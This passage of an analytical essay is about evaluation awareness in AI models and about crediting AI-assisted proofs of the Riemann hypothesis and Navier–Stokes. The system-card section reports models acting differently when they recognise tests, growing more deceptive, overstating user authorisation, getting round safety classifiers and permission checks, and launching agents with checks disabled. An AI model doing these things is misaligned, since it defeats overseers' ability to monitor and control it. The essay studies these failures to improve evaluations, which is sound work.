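*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies this technique, called steering, to six models with public weights, including versions of Qwen, Olmo, Gemma and Llama. It measures the internal signal with a probe (a simple classifier that reads the activations) and uses another AI model to judge how openly the answer refers to a test. The two measurements should be kept separate because an intervention could stop a model from mentioning the test without removing its internal recognition.

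Any large disturbance to a model might make it behave worse, so in a good experiment the evaluator also pushes the activations by the same amount in random directions. Suppose the misconduct rate is 4% normally, 11% with the test signal dampened, and 6% on average with random directions. The evaluator should attribute five of the seven percentage points of increase to the model's reduced recognition of the test, and the other two to general disruption.

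*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes steering a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, at three of its layers along a direction that separates tests from deployment. The steering changed the model's behavior on three tasks, while control runs with random directions of matching size reproduced none of the effects. Steering at that strength also modestly reduced accuracy on tests of general ability. The control results make it unlikely that disruption alone caused the behavioral changes, but an evaluator steering a larger model would still need to check that a similar loss of accuracy did not make it misunderstand its instructions.

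Anthropic has used this kind of intervention in its system cards since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. In early 2026, dampening Claude Opus 4.6's recognition of tests led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", according to its system card (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). The model cooperated more with harmful instructions and with users who wanted to misuse it. Other evaluations changed little. A similar intervention on Claude Opus 4.7 increased deception more than in any earlier Claude model, and Anthropic called this moderately concerning. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic said that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but reported only modest effects on behavior.

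thezvi also quotes Anthropic's argument that the Opus 4.6 result might not mean worse behavior in real use. Suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. A request for help with a crime can look suspicious because its story makes no sense, whether a tester or a criminal wrote it. If the model refuses because of that suspicion, dampening it would make the model more compliant in the experiment, but a real criminal would still arouse it.

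thezvi thinks this should not be hard to test. One way would be to measure the internal signal on real attempts at misuse that a company has already identified. If the signal is as strong there as in simulated attempts, the test result probably carries over. If it is much weaker, the model may be more compliant in real use than in the test.

Small effects are also hard to interpret. In Opus 4.6, steering reduced how often the model mentioned a test but had much less effect on how often it recognised one without saying so. Unchanged behaviour after the intervention doesn't show that the behaviour is independent of recognition unless the evaluator has shown that the model no longer recognises the test.

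### What the newest system cards report

In 2025, models already recognised tests often enough to spoil some of them. Longterm Wiki gives detection rates of 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22% for the earlier Opus 4.1. In October that year, Anthropic declined to publish full results from three groups of scenarios meant to tempt Claude Haiku 4.5 into blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime. The company explained that the model often said it was in a test, so its behaviour might not represent what it would do in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Longterm Wiki, Apollo later could not meaningfully assess Opus 4.6 for the same reason.

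By September 2026, Anthropic could look in more detail for signs that a model had recognised a test without saying so. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. An AI investigator used the tool to find places where the model's internal activity differed from its written reasoning.

In one simulated conversation, a user became heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model declined to make major decisions for them and kept recommending friends, family and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the translated activations described the conversation as one that somebody would score. In other transcripts, the model internally treated a situation as a fake opportunity to do something unauthorised, and did it anyway.

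These examples show that the model can recognise a test without saying so, both when it behaves well and when it behaves badly. They don't show how common each case is, because the investigator mostly examined transcripts of an early version of the model, and monitoring had already flagged those transcripts as concerning. They also don't show what the model would have done if it hadn't recognised a test. Anthropic says that the patterns match those in earlier models and do not indicate significant misalignment.

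The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, puts a number on unstated recognition. An AI judge scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal recognition of a test seemed to influence something the model chose to do. As cheema reports, the share of transcripts with such a score was:

| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
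| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Recognition with no apparent influence scored below 6, so the model may have recognised a test in many more than 43% of transcripts. cheema mainly objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, recognition changed Mythos 5.2's behavior.

That omission leaves a wide range of possible misconduct rates. Suppose that 2% of audits contained serious misconduct, and that recognition could have changed the outcome only in the 43%. Without recognition, the model would have misbehaved in 45% of audits if recognition had prevented misconduct in all of those, and in none if recognition had caused all the misconduct. Neither extreme is likely, but an evaluator can't determine which is closer from the share of influenced transcripts. Repeating the same audits with recognition dampened could narrow the range.

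Developers have partly acknowledged the problem. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It told readers to consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model up to then on an audit of thousands of simulated scenarios, and says the company's alignment tests now also include longer tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Realistic tests should be harder to recognise, but the figure for Opus 5.5 was still 36%, slightly above that for Mythos 5.1.

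### Comparing tests with ordinary use

Even if dampening removes a model's suspicion that it is being tested, its response to a contrived scenario such as a blackmail plot may be a poor guide to how it works on a spreadsheet. A more direct check is to see whether the model behaves the same way in real use.

Anthropic monitors its staff's use of new models. With Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In even rarer cases, the model launched other agents with permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic found no overtly malicious action or long-term strategic deception.

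This is valuable evidence because the work was real, but an evaluator can't directly compare the percentage with a rate from the audits. Test scenarios deliberately offer opportunities for misconduct, and most ordinary tasks don't. The figure also covers only what the monitoring caught. Anthropic was in fact watching, so these results, too, would include any good behaviour that came from expecting to be monitored.

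Replaying real conversations allows a closer comparison. An evaluator takes conversations that users had with an older model, removes personal details and has the new model write the next reply. The text comes from real users, so it should contain fewer signs of a test, and the evaluator can check this with the same internal probe. Replays are less useful for agents, because the new model may run a command that the old one didn't, and the evaluator then has to simulate the computer's response.

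Evaluators also need many replays to detect rare misconduct. If a type of misconduct occurs in one reply in 10,000, they need about 30,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Replaying only conversations in which the older model had an opportunity to misbehave would reduce that number, but the results would no longer give the rate of misconduct in ordinary use.

### Reducing supervision on the strength of a test record

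A good test record supports reducing supervision only to the extent that the model would behave the same way if it didn't believe it was being watched. GPT-6 Astra's 0% result is good evidence that it can stay within its permission under those test conditions. To use the result as evidence about unsupervised work, OpenAI would need to repeat the test with the model's recognition of the test dampened, confirm that the internal signal of recognition had fallen, and include random directions as a control. If the rate stayed near zero, the case for giving the model more freedom would be much stronger. If it rose towards GPT-5.6 Sol's 48%, much of the apparent improvement would depend on recognising the test.

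A company could remove visible approval requests from a random selection of low-risk sessions but keep recording everything the agent does. Reviewers who didn't know which sessions had approvals could then count the harmful actions the agent attempted in each group, including those a user refused. This would show whether the agent attempts more harm when nobody seems to be checking each step, separately from how much harm the approvers stop.

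In such a trial, the agent may still believe that its sessions are recorded, having learned from its training data or instructions that companies do this. If that belief is part of why it behaves well, recording is useful even when reviewers find no misconduct. If a company stopped recording because it had never caught any, the agent might start to misbehave.

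## Mathematical proofs: who found the idea

A proof's validity doesn't depend on whether the model that wrote it suspected a test, and a computer can check every step. Evaluators can therefore be surer of the result in mathematics than in any other case so far, but they are no surer of who produced it.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check mathematical arguments. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the proof passed four checks. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and Lean's core checker accepted every file. A second, independently written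 checker found no errors in the parts that the theorems depend on. A person still has to confirm that the formal statements mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and Rubinstein explains why they do.

All of these checks would have come out the same whether Alpöge had dictated the whole argument or typed one sentence and done nothing else. Counting who wrote which lines wouldn't show who found the idea either. Five days later, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems, so more than 99% of the original text was unnecessary.

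### What Alpöge and Claude each did

The best evidence about the division of labour is Alpöge's letter. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes it at length. The proof is based on an argument by the mathematician Stepanov, which settles a version of the hypothesis for function fields (number systems built from polynomials). Stepanov's method constructs a function that equals zero many times over, or "with multiplicity", at each of the points being counted. A function of limited complexity can have only so many zeros, so this limits the number of points. But multiplicity depends on derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

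Alpöge writes that he aimed to combine two ideas from a simplified "toy" problem and guided the work to the matching situation for whole numbers. This led him and Claude to chain together theta lifts, a standard way of carrying functions from one group of symmetries to another, with each link imitating some multiplicity. Claude then suggested using √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, or 1,000 links for the numbers up to a million. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admits to little mastery of some of the theory that the later steps use.

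So the human did not supply all the ideas and leave the machine to fill in details. Several of the attributions below could be checked against records:

| Contribution | Whom Alpöge credits | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| New ideas in the toy problem | Unclear | Dated notes and the earliest sessions |
| Moving to the matching situation for whole numbers | Himself | The message that proposed it, and what Claude had suggested before |
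| Length of the chain | Claude | Claude's first mention of √X, and the prompt before it |
| Technical work on the larger symmetry groups | Mostly Claude | Session logs and successive versions of the Lean files |

The letter includes a rough timeline from 6 October to 16 November, which Claude compiled after a search, so some records must exist. To judge who found the idea, an outsider would need the full sessions, including the abandoned ones. Even these could miss an idea Alpöge had on a walk, but they would show whether he led Claude to the √X suggestion without noticing, or whether he remembers as his own something Claude had mentioned a week earlier. In Douer and Meyer's experiments, people's ratings of their own contribution depended heavily on how good the machine seemed. Alpöge was in awe of Claude by the end, and he works for the company that sells it, so his account may understate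 his share.

Human involvement was much lighter in an earlier case. In August 2026, Claude improved a partial result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic says that the person running the session mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going". The messages contained no mathematics, but they seem to have helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress. If Claude would otherwise have stopped, the encouragement was necessary for the result, though a simple script could have sent it.

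### A proof by 10,000 agents

OpenAI's September 2026 proof concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. It shows that a fluid initially at rest can "blow up", reaching unlimited speed in a finite time, under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives this account of the work:

1. On 1 September, staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of seven. They set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and a few other hard problems.
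2. For Navier–Stokes, they gave some groups of AI agents the versions of the problem that call for a proof, and other groups the versions that call for a disproof.
3. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem in about 50 hours, finding a blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.
4. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
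5. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on to others.
6. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the solution 88 hours after the first agents started.

On this account, the staff supplied no step of the proof, but they decided where to use the computing power and which of the agents' findings to share with other agents. Without those decisions, the agents might have spent the week on unproductive variants. An evaluator could test whether the decisions needed staff by having another model make them, since they don't obviously require a person.

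### The dispute over earlier work

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Alpöge on the same family of problems, without their employers' involvement. By mid-August, they had found a blow-up in the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. They made the result public just before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

Buckmaster has several reasons for suspecting a connection. He and Alpöge had quietly chosen to attack Navier–Stokes through an outside force, and he knew of almost nobody else doing so. He doubts that a model given only the problem statement would take that direction within days. OpenAI's staff told the pair that the proof needed very little human input, but on a call they gradually described a whole team that had tried several approaches. According to Buckmaster, they also agreed that the first prompt was sent after information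 about the pair's work had reached OpenAI. The pair had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster stresses that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the drafts and that he is accusing nobody.

OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. Its Euler result differs from theirs because it needs no outside force. Scientific American reports that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said the model had solved Euler by totally different means. OpenAI concedes that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it calls this "unlikely". Smithsonian Magazine reports a later statement that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system.

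The choice of an outside force is weaker evidence than Buckmaster suggests, because both official versions of the problem that call for a disproof allow one. A team that tried every version would have reached it without a tip. The drafts are harder to dismiss. The statement covers the two months before the announcement, which include the August breakthrough, but the pair had worked together for most of a year, and it doesn't cover their earlier drafts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, no independent process has tested the two sides' accounts of their private conversations. An auditor with access to the training data could search it for the drafts, and could also read the dated prompts and the list of pages the agents consulted.

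OpenAI says that the rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge, along with the new model's strong performance, prompted its effort, and the rumour's influence is not in dispute. The rumour was partly wrong, because OpenAI believed the pair had solved Navier–Stokes when their result was on Euler. Hearing that somebody has solved a problem still suggests that the problem is worth a large budget. Buckmaster and Alpöge may therefore have affected when the proof appeared without contributing anything to its argument.

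### People outside the session

Two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, have a claim to credit however the dispute ends. Scientific American reports that they originally developed the approach the AI used. They had found blow-ups under rough forces, and Buckmaster describes his work with Alpöge as extending their programme to smooth forces. He thinks the basic idea is theirs and that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

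The Riemann proof also builds on earlier work. It draws on Stepanov's argument and on a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, which is where Alpöge's timeline starts. A proof that people credit to Anthropic's model therefore builds partly on work by a competitor's model.

A transcript can make such debts harder to see, because a model may have learned a method in training and present it without a source. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which AI systems worked without any human help. Several AI solutions to a problem in discrete geometry followed an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, in places line by line, and reused its terms and even its labels without citing it. The referees could tell because they knew the field. An evaluator with only the session log would have seen a machine working alone and might have credited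 it with the method.

### Grading and documenting the help

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in early 2026 to grade AI-assisted mathematics on two separate scales. One runs from mainly human work through collaboration to essentially autonomous work, and the other rates the result's significance. They also proposed publishing an "interaction card" with the important prompts and responses. Separate scales are useful because an AI can prove a minor theorem alone or collaborate closely with people on a famous one.

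The public record of AI work on Erdős problems, the hundreds of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, lists problems that AI solved alone separately from those it solved with people. It has another category for cases in which AI only found a solution already in print.

The middle of such a scale covers a wide range of cases. The Riemann proof is plainly a collaboration. The Navier–Stokes proof could count as autonomous if only mathematical suggestions matter, or as a collaboration if directing the search also matters. Publishing the underlying record lets readers apply either standard.

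AGMAI, an advisory group of mathematicians, received over 600 replies to a survey about how AI companies should release mathematical results generated by AI. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, the chain of thought or a summary of it, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asks them to cite earlier papers that contain the same ideas, even if the model found those ideas independently. The London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) describes similar advice for individual researchers, who should disclose their use of AI and cite prior work.

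A summary of the reasoning may leave out where an idea first appeared, so it is a poor substitute for the transcript. But transcripts can be too long for anyone to read. The agents on the Navier–Stokes problem sent each other 2.7 million messages. In a case like that, a company could publish every human message and make the rest searchable.

### First Proof: limiting the help in advance

Another way to avoid arguments about human help is to rule it out before the work starts. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their unpublished research in February 2026. They had already proved the answers, in about five pages or less, and posted the proofs in encrypted form. The proofs had not appeared online or in a talk before, so an AI system couldn't look them up. Anyone could try the questions for about a week, and the team asked participants to share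 a complete transcript.

The amount of human help remained in dispute after this first round. OpenAI said its staff had supplied no proof ideas, but they asked the model to expand some proofs after experts had commented, and on some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. Google DeepMind reported that its system had worked without human intervention. The organisers verified neither account, and they expected that going back and forth with a model would produce better answers than a single try.

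For the second round, in June, the organisers ran everything themselves:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | Participants | The organisers |
| Help during the run | No enforced limit | None; one attempt within 24 hours |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | Two or three expert referees per solution, who didn't know which system wrote it |
| Autonomy, in the organisers' words | "Not verified" | "Near-guaranteed" |

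The four systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs, built by university teams, that call publicly available models. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Two more received a solution that substantial human work might repair. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. One system solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees.

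This is strong evidence that AI systems could prove some research-level statements alone. But seven out of ten is the combined result of four systems, and each may have solved far fewer. If each had an independent 25% chance on every problem, at least one of the four would succeed 68% of the time. To benefit from all four, a mathematician would have to pick out the correct solution. The referees found that the AI solutions tended to treat routine steps in great detail and gloss over the hardest ones, which makes it difficult for non-experts to tell which solution is correct.

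People had also done much of the work before the systems started. As Abouzaid and colleagues point out, research includes deciding what to ask and developing the concepts needed to answer it, and First Proof tests only the last stage, finding the proof. The choice of problems, however, made the test harder for the systems, because no model in a preliminary test had solved any of the final ten. The results therefore don't measure how often the systems would solve research problems in general.

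### Taking the hints away

First Proof can't be applied to a proof that already exists. An evaluator could instead rerun the work without the human's hints, as in the oversight-removal studies of software agents. The rerun would have to use the same version of the model as the original work, without access to anything published since, because a newer version might have learned the finished proof.

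Repeating an entire project can be too expensive. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, puts the cost of the Navier–Stokes effort at "millions of dollars". A cheaper test is to restore the session to just before an important hint and let the model continue many times, with and without the hint. For the Riemann proof, a good place to start would be the message in which Alpöge moved the work from the toy problem to whole numbers.

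Suppose that 12 of 20 continuations with the hint reach the next major step, compared with 2 of 20 without it, so the hint raises the chance of success from 10% to 60%. The model could still have reached the step without the hint, because 20 independent attempts with a 10% chance each have an 88% chance of at least one success. It would need ten attempts on average without the hint and fewer than two with it, so the hint mainly saved about five sixths of the computation. If the hint had instead opened up an approach the model never tries on its own, more attempts without it would not have helped.

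Ten failures without the hint would not be enough to show this, because at 95% confidence the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26%. Either of two hints may also be enough on its own, so the evaluator should test removing both as well as each one alone. Replacing a hint with plain encouragement is also worth trying, given what happened in August. An evaluator who also had results for the human alone could calculate a Shapley value, but nobody can rerun Alpöge's October work without Claude.

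### Counting the failures

A person can contribute without giving any hints, by choosing problems that suit the model and reporting only the successes. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) allows for this in a template for statements about what AI can do. The template has separate blanks for the cost, the level of human supervision and the success rate, so that nobody can quietly omit one of them.

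The number of attempts can greatly change how capable a system appears. In early 2026, Google DeepMind researchers used Gemini on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. They reported progress on 13, but eight of those already had solutions in the literature. That left five apparently new solutions, or 0.7% of the problems attempted. An announcement that mentioned only the five solutions would have been true but would have suggested a far more capable system.

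OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September. That is extraordinary however many problems the model attempted, but 100 successes in 150 attempts would justify much more confidence about the next problem than 100 in 10,000. The advisory group (AGMAI) wants companies that release many results at once to say how they chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

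*ProofCouncil* (2026) describes one of the university systems in First Proof. The system's developers asked mathematicians, mainly at ETH Zurich, for open problems they wanted an AI system to attempt. The paper reports on 33 problems in total, 30 from researchers and three from the Erdős list, and includes runs that ended in technical errors. Having outsiders supply the problems makes it harder for developers to favour ones their system is likely to solve.

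It isn't always clear what counts as a failed attempt. OpenAI's September effort covered every open Millennium problem and solved one, but the staff moved agents away from the others once Navier–Stokes looked promising. Navier–Stokes accounts for about 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) that the agents produced on all the problems. The unsolved problems therefore show little about what the model could have done with the same resources. Failures within a successful project also matter. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work before its August result. Those failures give some idea of how much work the result took, but they don't reduce the credit for it.

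If a model writes its proofs in Lean, a computer can check them and discard the invalid ones, so a person no longer contributes by reading through 50 drafts to find a valid one. This check doesn't show whether the theorem is worth proving.

### From guided proofs to unguided research

The Riemann proof shows that a model can contribute ideas an expert did not have and complete a very long argument. We don't know whether Claude would have looked for a Stepanov-style argument by itself, or known which toy problem to take seriously, because nobody has run it without Alpöge. The Navier–Stokes proof is better evidence about work without mathematical guidance, but people still chose the problem and redirected the search when a promising result appeared.

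A university or company that wants a model to run its own research programme needs to know how well the model chooses questions and when it gives up on bad ones. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal yet for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. One possible trial would give a model a field instead of a problem, a fixed budget, and six months without human messages. Mathematicians would then judge all its work alongside that of human researchers, without knowing which was which. They would need to see abandoned projects too, because otherwise a model that pursued 200 dull questions and one good one would seem to choose questions well.
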